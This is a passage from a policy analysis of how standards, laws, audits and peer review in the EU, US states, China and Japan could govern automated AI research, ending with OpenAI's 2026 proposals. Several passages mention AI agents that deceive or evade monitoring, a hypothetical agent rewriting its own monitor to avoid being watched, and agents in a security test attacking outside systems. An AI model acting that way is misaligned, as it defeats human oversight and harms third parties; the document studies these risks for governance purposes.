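Research automation is even further removed, because it concerns how a company makes a model. The tuna case partly addresses this problem. The WTO treated the labelling rules as covered because they applied to a product, even though the way fishermen catch a tuna leaves no trace in the can. *Tuna* notes that the WTO also accepted that the United States could seek to protect dolphins outside its territory, at least when it acted only on its own market.

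By analogy, the EU could require every model sold in Europe to come with a report on how much of the research behind it was done by AI, even if that research took place in California. A rule on research with a model that the company never sells would involve no product, so the trade agreement would give governments no reason to converge on one standard. Such research is also the hardest for outsiders to see.

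### How a European standard gains legal effect

Europe has the most developed system for turning voluntary standards into a way of meeting the law. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, to write a standard for a particular law. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, prepares the text, and the national bodies vote on it. The Commission then checks the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the harmonised standard is cited, the law presumes that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers.

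A company can use another method, but it has to show that the method is good enough. If suitable standards aren't available, the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications".

In 2023 the European Commission requested AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and quality management. All ten concern high-risk systems, and they don't include general capability or the automation of AI research.

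Article 55 of the Act does leave an opening for a measurement standard. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, and requires their providers to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This requirement presupposes a kind of document that SC 42 hasn't written. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

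#### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not settle quality management

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI, drafted a new standard for this, prEN 18286, although adopting the international AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, would have been the quickest solution. It opened the draft to public comment in October 2025.

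The two texts have different purposes. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own objectives, decides which risks to accept and chooses controls to suit. Article 17 of the Act concerns a particular product and the harm it could do to other people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It also lists what the provider must document, including procedures for testing before, during and after development, monitoring the product once it is on the market, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

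A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could meet ISO/IEC 42001 with a management system that sets goals for customer satisfaction and cost. It would still break European law if it had no procedure for telling a national authority that the software had discriminated. Europe's drafters could reuse the structure of a management system, but they had to tie it to each legal duty.

If a standard for research automation let each laboratory set its own objectives, a regulator that needed to impose a fixed duty would have to rewrite the standard.

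### Did Europe adopt China's data standard?

In contrast, Europe took over the whole text of ISO/IEC 5259-4, a Chinese-led standard on data quality for machine learning. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of a Chinese institute, said in November 2026 that EU bodies had taken it as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance, 科技日报 reported. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported a stronger version of his claim, that the European Union had adopted the standard.

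European records support part of this. CEN approved the text on 18 May 2025, ten months after its international publication, according to the front matter of the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). CEN and CENELEC endorsed it "without any modification". Standards bodies in 34 countries then had until November 2025 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. DIN, the German standards body, lists the German edition as current.

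CEN and CENELEC, whose members include the standards bodies of the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, are not EU institutions. A text they adopt becomes a European Standard, but it has legal effect under EU law only if the Commission cites it.

There is no sign of that citation. In June 2026, the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS (2025), listed "None" under directives or regulations. The European foreword also doesn't mention a request from the Commission, which the foreword to a harmonised standard normally does. The Commission could have cited the text between June and November, although the Chinese official didn't say that it had.

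"Technical reference" could also mean something weaker. CEN-CENELEC's technical report *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2025) cites another part of the same series, ISO/IEC 5259-2, alongside EU laws such as the AI Act, so European drafters clearly use the series. The Chinese claim is therefore right if it means that Europe adopted the text, but unproven if it means that regulators use that text to judge compliance. The Bulgarian version is wrong about who adopted it.

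The standard's content also limits its relevance to frontier research. It gives guidance on planning, acquiring, labelling and checking the data used to train and evaluate models, without specifying tools. A laboratory whose agents label training data could use the standard to document that work, but it provides no way to measure how much of the laboratory's research the agents do.

### The Code of Practice on automated research

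For the most capable models, Europe's main text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with about a thousand participants and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Other companies must show compliance in another way. Companies can also be selective, as when xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta declined to sign.

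The Code covers automated research in two places. It lists automating AI research and development among the model capabilities that signatories should consider when they look for systemic risks. It also makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and gives autonomously creating or improving AI systems as one way this risk may arise.

Signatories to the Code must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't yet reached, and state in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They choose the measures and threshold values themselves, so two signatories could assess automated research in ways that can't be compared.

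OpenAI uses this freedom in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which closely follows the Code's definition of loss of control and sets three tiers.

| Tier | Ability | Deception and evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable on complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Roughly equal to an expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its reasoning |
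| 3 | Better than the best experts on most complex projects, and able to work alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

If a model had the ability described in tier 2 and the honesty described in tier 1, the table alone would not be enough to classify it. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

The tiers don't depend on how much of a company's research is done by AI, so a company could let its AI agents choose the experiments without changing tier.

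### What the AI Act leaves out inside a laboratory

The Act also excludes much of what happens before a model reaches customers. Article 2 excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

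Lawmakers had good reasons for the exclusions. Without them, a university group might need a compliance file for a model it planned to delete after a month. But the exclusions don't depend on scale, so they can also apply to a company running thousands of research agents.

Under a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties for models also shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

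How this applies to automated research is debatable. A developer might argue that an agent running experiments is a purely internal tool. A regulator could answer that if the company relies on the agent to build its next commercial model, it can't provide that product without the agent. The regulator's reading seems better where agents do most of the research, but recitals only guide interpretation, and a company could contest that reading for years.

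Consider a developer with three models. It sells the first, is training the second and uses the third only for research.

| Model | What the developer does with it | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sells access to customers | The duties for general-purpose models apply, and systemic risk is covered if the model is capable enough |
| Second | Is still training it for sale | The exclusion for development generally applies, but the developer must notify the Commission once training passes a set amount of computing power |
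| Third | Runs research agents on it and never sells it | Probably outside the Act, unless regulators treat it as essential to a product |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Regulators learn from this notice that a large model exists, but they don't learn what it does in the laboratory.

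Once the first model is on the market, the duty to assess its risks includes those that stem from its development. The Code also calls for signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. A regulator could use these provisions to ask how much of the first model AI had built, but they are much less useful for the third.

The oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act don't cover AI research, because it isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes education, employment and law enforcement.

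### The federal approach in the United States

American policy starts from the view that industry should lead. NIST's 2024 plan supported voluntary, market-driven standards, with the federal government as one stakeholder among many. A 1995 law generally requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless this would be illegal or impractical. The law resembles the WTO rule, but it applies only when an agency has a regulation to write, and no federal regulation on measuring frontier AI exists.

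CAISI can make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models and publish guidelines, and it represents American interests in international work on evaluation. OpenAI (2025) said it was committed to working with CAISI to evaluate capabilities related to national security. CAISI's founding instructions in 2025 emphasised cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so measuring the share of research done by AI would extend its work into a new area.

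CAISI can't set a binding threshold, stop a release or compel a company to hand over a model, because its parent agency, NIST, has no regulatory powers of that kind. *Super intelligence*, NIST's overview of the field, describes the work as research, testing, guidelines, standards and best practices. If a developer refused to share its records on automated research, CAISI would have to persuade it.

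### Standards in state law

States have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices.

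The law's reference to standards is weak because it doesn't name one or require a company to meet one. OpenAI writes that its approach is "informed by" standards including ISO 42001 and NIST's risk management framework. It is more definite about information security, and describes its programme as aligned with four ISO standards. It uses its own tiers for capabilities because there is no international standard to follow.

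California does cover some activity inside the laboratory. A large developer must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any such assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The third model in the earlier example could therefore fall under California's law but not Europe's.

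The duty concerns only catastrophic risk, not automation itself, so a company could report a low risk without saying how much of its research is directed by AI. OpenAI's framework applies to models released to outsiders and, "in some cases", to internal use where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight.

#### One document for two laws

OpenAI uses this framework for both California's act and the EU's Code, in effect combining the two systems without a standards body. The framework defines "systemic" risk to include what California calls catastrophic risk, and its threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, matches California's. Its four risk categories, which include harmful manipulation, match the European list.

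In August 2025, before California passed its law, OpenAI asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed a framework such as the EU's Code. This would have spared companies duplicate work, but it would also have let a voluntary agreement, whose terms might be private, substitute for a public duty. California accepted a much smaller version. The state can designate federal rules or guidance that a company may follow for reporting safety incidents, but signing the EU's Code doesn't replace the state's framework.

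California's Department of Technology must also review the law's main definitions every year and consider thresholds in international standards. If SC 42 published an accepted measure of capability, the department could recommend that the law use it instead of computing power. Taking that one definition from a much longer document would be a simple case of selective adoption.

#### New York and Illinois

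New York lawmakers amended the state's RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law. The act also relies on frameworks that developers write and publish, and it assigns oversight to an office within the Department of Financial Services. The similarity helps companies that operate in both states, but each company still chooses its own measures, which is also the main weakness of California's law.

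Illinois adds an audit requirement. An earlier version of California's bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

An auditor whose only criterion is a developer's own framework can find that the company ran the tests it promised, but not that the tests were adequate. Two companies that measure research automation differently could both pass, and the reports still wouldn't show which had automated more. A measurement standard would be more useful in Illinois than in a state that requires only publication, because an auditor could apply the same method to every developer.

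### China: adoption in both directions

China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as national standard GB/T 45081 in 2024 and labelled it identical to the original. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. Europe wrote its own text to meet a specific legal duty. China had no such duty attached to this standard, so it could easily copy the whole text.

China wrote its own documents for testing large models. GB/T 45288.2, from 2025, sets out indicators and methods for evaluating them, for which SC 42 had no equivalent to adopt. China's rules on the safety of generated content specify both a test method and a pass threshold. A 2024 technical document, which later became the basis of a national standard, requires providers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and obtain acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. This threshold concerns prohibited and harmful content rather than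 capability, but it shows that Chinese drafters are willing to write an exact value into a standards document, whereas the international TR 42106 omits such values.

China's rules for generative AI also have exclusions similar to the EU's. The 2023 interim measures don't apply to companies or research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering a service to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover an unreleased research model.

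China also promotes its own standards abroad. It has published foreign-language versions of 15 national AI standards and is preparing 78 for translation into 12 languages, 科技日报 reported. The languages already available include English and Lao, according to 24 Chasa. A country without its own committee of AI experts may find a finished Chinese standard easier to adopt than an international one that is years from completion. If enough countries did this, China's methods could become common practice before SC 42 voted on any of them.

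### Japan: a translation without a mandate

Japan published ISO/IEC 42001 as JIS Q 42001 in 2025. The Japanese edition mainly changes the language and keeps the technical content and structure of the original. A Japanese company can now use the standard in Japanese and show foreign customers that it follows the same requirements as competitors abroad.

An international standard imposes no legal duty by itself. Japan's 2025 AI law sets no fines for developers and relies on cooperation and government guidelines, which it requires to be in line with international norms. A future international standard on the automation of AI research could therefore enter Japanese policy quickly, as guidance. A laboratory that ignored it would face questions from the government and perhaps customers, but no penalty under that law.

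### What each jurisdiction has adopted

The international standards that jurisdictions have adopted without changes mainly cover how to manage an organisation or its data. Jurisdictions have written their own rules for measuring AI capability or left the choice to companies, and they have not adopted a common measure of research automation.

| Jurisdiction | Capability measurement | Research automation | Human oversight |
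|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Requires standardised evaluation of models with systemic risk, but has no harmonised standard for it | The Code names it as a capability to consider, and companies set the tiers | A legal duty for high-risk systems, which doesn't extend to research agents as such |
| United States, federal | Voluntary guidance and testing through NIST and CAISI | No required measure | No general duty for AI laboratories |
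| California | Companies publish their own thresholds and describe how they use standards | No shared measure, though internal use is covered where it creates catastrophic risk | Companies must address models that circumvent oversight |
| New York | Much the same approach as California | No shared measure | Depends largely on each company's framework |
| Illinois | No international measurement standard to audit against | No shared measure to audit against | Adds an audit duty |
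| China | Its own recommended standard for evaluating large models | No common measure, and unreleased models fall outside the generative AI rules | An identical edition of ISO/IEC 42001, which is voluntary |
| Japan | Guidance, with no binding test | No common measure | An identical edition of ISO/IEC 42001, which is voluntary |

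## How a voluntary standard gains force and who checks compliance

A company that ignores ISO/IEC 42001 breaks no law in Japan or China, but it could lose a customer who wants a certificate. Voluntary standards gain force mostly through customers, insurers and judges, who can refuse to buy from a company, insure it or rule in its favour. They all depend on someone checking whether the company follows the standard, and for frontier AI that checking has barely started.

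### Buyers, insurers and courts

A buyer can make a standard binding on a seller by writing it into a contract. If a bank's contract for an AI system requires the seller to follow a named standard, a seller that doesn't is in breach. Governments are especially powerful buyers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments make outside audits a condition of purchase, with stricter conditions for health and defence. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have a stake in this recommendation.

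Much depends on the evidence a buyer accepts. US government memo M-26-04 requires federal agencies to ensure that the models they use are accurate and ideologically neutral. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework*, a newsletter from an evaluation company, objects that relying on sellers' own evaluations moves the problem down the chain without solving it.

Public rules often accept self-assessment too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions, of which 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed an independent third party (some offered a choice). One of the stronger rules, from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A developer that sells to those institutions therefore faces an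 outside check that no AI law requires.

Insurers can charge developers less if they comply with a standard. Suppose an insurer expects a developer to have a 2% chance of a $50 million claim each year, and would lower that estimate to 1% after a satisfactory audit. The expected cost of claims would fall from $1 million to $500,000 a year. If the insurer passes on the saving, the developer would recover the cost of a $300,000 audit within a year. That price is the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit. Armilla, an AI insurance company, argues that credible and comparable evidence makes this kind of pricing easier. But insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and a developer whose policy excludes a risk can't lower its premium by reducing that risk.

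In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant was reasonably careful, and it can use a published standard as evidence of what careful companies do. Following common practice isn't a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few owners supplied radios at the time. A developer that followed a weak industry standard could be held liable for the same reason.

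These routes are less promising for research automation than for products. A buyer wants to know whether a model works and is safe to use, and has little reason to ask who chose the experiments behind it. An insurer that thought weak oversight made claims more likely might ask. A lawsuit would require someone to suffer harm and then trace it to something researchers failed to notice months earlier.

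### How a company gets certified

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. For ISO/IEC 42001, accredited certification usually works like this:

1. The company decides which activities its AI management system will cover, assesses their risks and chooses controls. It then audits itself and has its managers review the results.
2. It hires a certification body. A separate accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, has already assessed whether the certification body is competent.
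3. Auditors read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures.
4. The company corrects any serious failures, and the certification body issues a certificate that states which activities it covers.
5. Auditors return for smaller checks, normally every year, and repeat the full audit before the certificate expires after three years.

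Accreditation matters because anyone can issue a certificate. But it doesn't remove the auditor's main conflict of interest, since the company being audited still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent research into other ways of paying auditors.

Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates that cover model development as well as products. Suppose one of them requires a senior researcher to approve every large training run, and an auditor samples ten runs and finds a signed approval for each. The certificate would show that the rule exists and that people followed it in the sample, but not whether the researcher read the plan, whether an AI system wrote it, or whether the resulting model was dangerous.

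A customer also could not use the two certificates to compare the companies, because each company sets its own objectives. One developer might let agents start experiments freely while another required approval for each experiment, and both could be certified. The certificates do show that each company has assigned responsibilities and keeps records, both of which any later audit of its research would need.

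Auditors can assess products, processes, organisations and people as well as management systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a review of current methods. A comprehension audit, in which auditors question researchers about their own work, would be an assessment of people.

### The Appia Foundation

A standard can be too general for an assessor to apply directly. If it calls for "appropriate" testing, two competent assessors might demand different evidence. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June to write the missing criteria that assessors need to apply general standards.

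Appia had 13 initial members. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI develop frontier models, and Arm, Ericsson, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens make or design industrial and electronic products. The others were Mastercard, the insurance company Armilla AI, the compliance company Naaia and the testing company Nemko. The list did not include Anthropic, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

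The foundation plans two layers of free, public specifications. "Requirements and Guidance" will set out what a company has to do, and "Assessment Enablement" will set out how to check that the company has done it. For the rule on appropriate testing, the first layer might require a developer to report its model's error rate on a certain kind of task. The second might specify the number of test questions and the records an assessor must see.

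Companies will also be able to reuse evidence. For example, a company might sell a hospital a scheduling tool built on an OpenAI model. If OpenAI has already shown that the model meets the relevant specifications, the toolmaker can pass on that evidence and have assessors examine only what it added. This avoids a lot of duplicate work, but an error in the first assessment would affect every company that relied on it. The toolmaker would also still need to test the model and its additions together, because a model can behave differently once it has new tools.

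OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes this checking by third parties as a "critical missing trust layer". OpenAI also lists what a report on a frontier evaluation should disclose:

- the system tested, its tools and its test harness
- how the evaluators drew out its capabilities
- the resources available to it
- the checks they made on the results

An Appia specification could turn this list into requirements. OpenAI also belongs to SC 42 and NIST's AI Consortium, so it could propose much the same text to several bodies.

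Appia's members write the specifications in working groups open to all of them, according to Nemko Digital, so developers help set the criteria for judging their own models, alongside companies that hope to sell assessments or insurance. Insurers have some reason to want strict criteria, since they lose money if a bad model passes. The larger limitation for automated research is that Appia's system follows products from supplier to customer, so a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory has no customer to ask for the evidence.

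### What outside evaluators can see

An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model can't learn much about how the developer made it. To address this problem, one document sets minimum conditions for any independent evaluation, and another describes increasingly thorough audits.

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum released AEF-1, a voluntary standard and checklist that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Evaluators can use it to show how they met those conditions. The forum's founders include METR, RAND, SecureBio and the research lab Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Bodkin and colleagues note that AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documentation. It doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code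 or the people who built the system.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. At the first level, auditors run the model through an API, without seeing inside it. The proposal's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Document or level | What outsiders can see | Length and estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | The AI system, data and documentation | Depends on the evaluation |
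| AAL-1 (limited) | Several versions of a model through an API, its written reasoning, company statements and interviews with key staff | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Also samples of training logs, computing records, past decisions and incidents, and interviews across departments | Months, $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Also the inside of every model, all training data, and any process or decision | Several years, several million dollars a year |
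| AAL-4 (very high) | Also the hardware, tamper-evident logs and the physical sites at short notice | Continuous, several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor would mostly have to trust a developer's figure for how much research AI leads. AAL-2 gives much better evidence because auditors could use computing records to check how much capacity agents use, compare approvals with actual decisions, and ask staff whether the official procedure matches what they do. They could also repeat some of the company's evaluations. They would still have to assume that their sample was representative and that nobody was deceiving them.

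AAL-3 auditors would review large training runs and releases as they happen and could look for undisclosed runs. AAL-4 is for cases where one side expects the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow it from arms control and suggest it for verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026 they regarded AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if enough investment began soon. METR's October assessment of Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but others gained only modestly from METR's greater access because of Anthropic's redactions.

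Developers also decide whether to allow an assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms use outside assessors to support their internal teams "where appropriate". Assessment contracts are usually private, so Adan and colleagues, who used AEF-1 to analyse evaluation projects, had to judge independence and access from visible signs.

### Who checks the auditors

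If developers can choose among auditors, the lenient ones may win the most business. One response is a proposal by Hadfield and Clark, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, that governments require AI developers to have their compliance verified by licensed private bodies. The government would then have to judge only a few verifiers, which takes expertise but is easier than inspecting every laboratory. A verifier that passed everyone could lose its licence if the government noticed and was willing to act.

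Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for this reason, modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The new body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators must be under the Code of Practice.

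A public register of auditors is a lighter measure. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report misconduct. A register helps buyers find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained, but it doesn't test auditors' competence or oblige developers to hire them.

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

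Such a promise can still have legal effects. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had met the accord's terms might face a claim for misleading them. But without an agreed measurement standard, the external auditors, like those in Illinois, will have only each company's own rules to audit against.

### The Basel Committee's standards for banks

Governments have made a non-binding standard work in banking. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international minimum requirements. Its decisions "do not have legal force", according to its charter, but members commit to putting the standards into domestic law by an agreed date and to letting other members review the result.

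The Basel standards set both a method of measurement and a threshold. A bank divides its capital by its risk-weighted assets, in which riskier loans count for more, and the result must be at least 8%, before any extra buffers. If €100 million of loans to small firms count in full, the bank needs €8 million of capital, but if national law lets it count them as €75 million, it needs only €6 million to report 8%. A country can weaken the standard by changing the measurement without changing the threshold, so reviewers have to compare both.

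#### How a peer review works

The Basel Committee began its peer reviews in 2012. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes a process that takes about a year. The jurisdiction first assesses its own rules. Experts from other members then compare those rules with the Basel text line by line. They also study data from a sample of banks, which normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets, to judge how much each difference matters.

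The jurisdiction sees a draft report with provisional grades and has a short time to comment. It can sometimes fix a problem before the final grade by changing its rules before a cut-off date. A second team checks the draft, and the whole Committee approves the report before publication.

#### The European Union's grade

In December 2014 the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* found that the EU had departed from the standards. It rated eight of the 14 parts of the EU's rules compliant and four largely compliant. The part that lets banks estimate credit risk with their own models was "materially non-compliant", mainly because of how it treated lending to companies, small businesses and governments. The rules on derivatives were "non-compliant" because they exempted certain contracts from a capital charge.

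The EU's overall grade was "materially non-compliant", the second lowest of four. Bloomberg's *Basel Faults EU for Deviations From International Bank Standards* reported that no jurisdiction had received a lower one. The Committee was willing to publish this embarrassing result even though nine EU countries made up a large share of its members.

The United States was "largely compliant" overall, but it had also departed from the standards. *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (World Economic Forum, 2014) explains that two parts of the US rules fell short because an American law stops bank regulations from referring to credit ratings. A legislature can therefore prevent a regulator from keeping its promise to the Committee.

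#### Why it worked, and where it is failing

The Basel Committee can't fine a government for a bad grade. Its reviews work by showing other regulators and the markets where a country has departed from the standard, and the Committee reports that many jurisdictions have changed their rules in response. Das and Byres (2024), in *Basel Committee at 50*, credit this openness and the reviews' focus on the most important gaps, though Byres is not a neutral judge because he used to run the Committee's secretariat. They also describe resistance from countries that put national interests first, and say this resistance grew as memories of the 2008 financial crisis faded.

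That resistance has continued. The output floor, one of the newest Basel rules, limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. *Europe’s next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the American rejection of the floor had left Europe with difficult decisions. A month later, the European Commission adopted measures to soften its market-risk rules for three years from January 2027. It wanted to protect European banks while other major jurisdictions delayed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. Published grades can expose a departure from the standard, but they can't stop a large jurisdiction from using another's delay to justify its own.

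#### What AI lacks

Basel reviewers can compare rules line by line because the agreed text specifies exact calculations. Automated AI research has no such text, and companies measure different things. Without an equivalent of the output floor, a developer could also choose whichever internal measure gave the most favorable result.

The Basel Committee's members include bank supervisors, so reviewers can get data through people with legal powers to demand it, whereas CAISI depends on developers' consent. The Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* cover 28 jurisdictions with 90% of the world's banking assets, including both China and the United States. The Network of AI institutes leaves out China. SC 42 includes both countries, but it writes standards and doesn't grade how governments use them.

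Only a few companies train frontier models, which is an advantage for AI because a review covering most frontier research would involve far fewer companies than a review of the world's banks. Governments have a weaker political motive, though. They agreed to peer review after a financial crisis that hurt many of them at once, and AI has not yet caused shared losses on that scale.

Peer review would also need to be backed by ordinary inspection. Basel reviewers grade a country's rules but don't assess how well its supervisors work or whether any particular bank has enough capital. If governments copied this system for AI, a country could earn the top grade for its rules on automated research even if nobody inspected its laboratories.

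## Proposals for non-binding international standards on automated AI research

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed that countries start writing non-binding international standards on automated AI research, and called on the United States to lead the work. Countries would need to agree on such standards before anyone could review their national rules against them, as the Basel Committee does for banking.

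### OpenAI's September proposal

The standards would apply only to frontier models and the companies that build them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, listed three areas they could cover:

- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and how much autonomous research happens inside a company
- how people should oversee automated research, including which processes should trigger immediate human review
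- how to classify, track and report incidents, with severity levels that all countries share

Suppose an agent at a laboratory rewrites part of the program that monitors other agents. The laboratory would count this work in its figure for autonomous research. If changes to monitors were on the list of processes that trigger review, a person would have to examine the change at once. If the agent had made the change to avoid being watched, the laboratory would report the incident with a severity level that a regulator in another country would understand.

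OpenAI left the list of processes to whoever drafts the standard, and the length of that list would affect how many reviewers a company needs. Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 20,000 agent decisions in August. If each block triggered a ten-minute review, the company would need about 22 full-time reviewers. A list ten times as broad would require more than 200, who might start approving changes without reading them. The drafters would also have to decide whether the agent must stop while someone reviews its work. People have much less control if the agent carries on during the review, even if the review starts immediately.

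OpenAI wants to build on the AI safety institutes of ten countries and have CAISI and national industry bodies run the standard-setting. Its list differs from the Network's membership by including Germany and India, though InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI also pointed to the Network itself. The drafters would consult independent experts, academics, and developers of both open and closed models. OpenAI also wants secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another about vulnerabilities.

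OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". The proposal deliberately let each government decide whether and how to write them into its own law. In the terms used for car emissions, OpenAI proposed an international method and one modest consequence, human review, and left limits and penalties to national governments.

### From a federal blueprint to an international standard

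OpenAI had already suggested that frontier developers agree on safety principles among themselves. Its plans for governments developed over the summer of 2026, and the changes affect how well a non-binding standard could work.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, is a blueprint for American federal law. It called the lack of reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement an urgent problem and proposed that CAISI develop them. Developers would share their measurements with CAISI, and CAISI-certified outside assessors would periodically check them. Internationally, the institutes would develop shared methods and might eventually help governments judge whether agreed safeguards were working.

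Much of OpenAI's plan was mandatory. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz objected that it was unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggested that a model was too dangerous to deploy.

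In an opinion piece for the Financial Times on 1 July, Sam Altman called for an international forum led by the United States. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give countries and companies access to the technology if they "participate and follow the rules". Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which polices civilian nuclear energy, as one precedent for the forum.

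Access to the technology would have been a reason to join. In Cihon's terms, it would have made an enforced standard more like a network standard, which companies follow because they benefit. The September proposal offered no comparable reward. It was modeled on aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their national authority.

The comparison to aviation is reasonable because countries can also depart from the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards, though they must notify it of the differences. American regulators assess whether other countries' aviation authorities meet those standards. If a country fails, its airlines can't add flights to the United States. Airlines therefore face consequences for their regulators' failings, even though the organization itself can't fine anyone. OpenAI's proposal includes shared standards but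 nothing comparable to the flight restriction.

The proposed scope of incident reporting grew over the same months. In June OpenAI wanted companies to report critical incidents involving deployed models. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) supported a duty to notify victims when a model breaks into their systems during development or evaluation. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reported that by 21 September an OpenAI official was saying international standards should cover incidents both in tests and in the real world. This is a major improvement for automated research, because most of the agents involved never reach a customer. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as a preview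 of the risks and not as a result of recursive self-improvement.

Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, had also wanted compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", alongside mandatory national law. The three areas in the September proposal include no rule for slowing or stopping development. OpenAI returned to the idea on 30 November, when it called for a first limit on capability.

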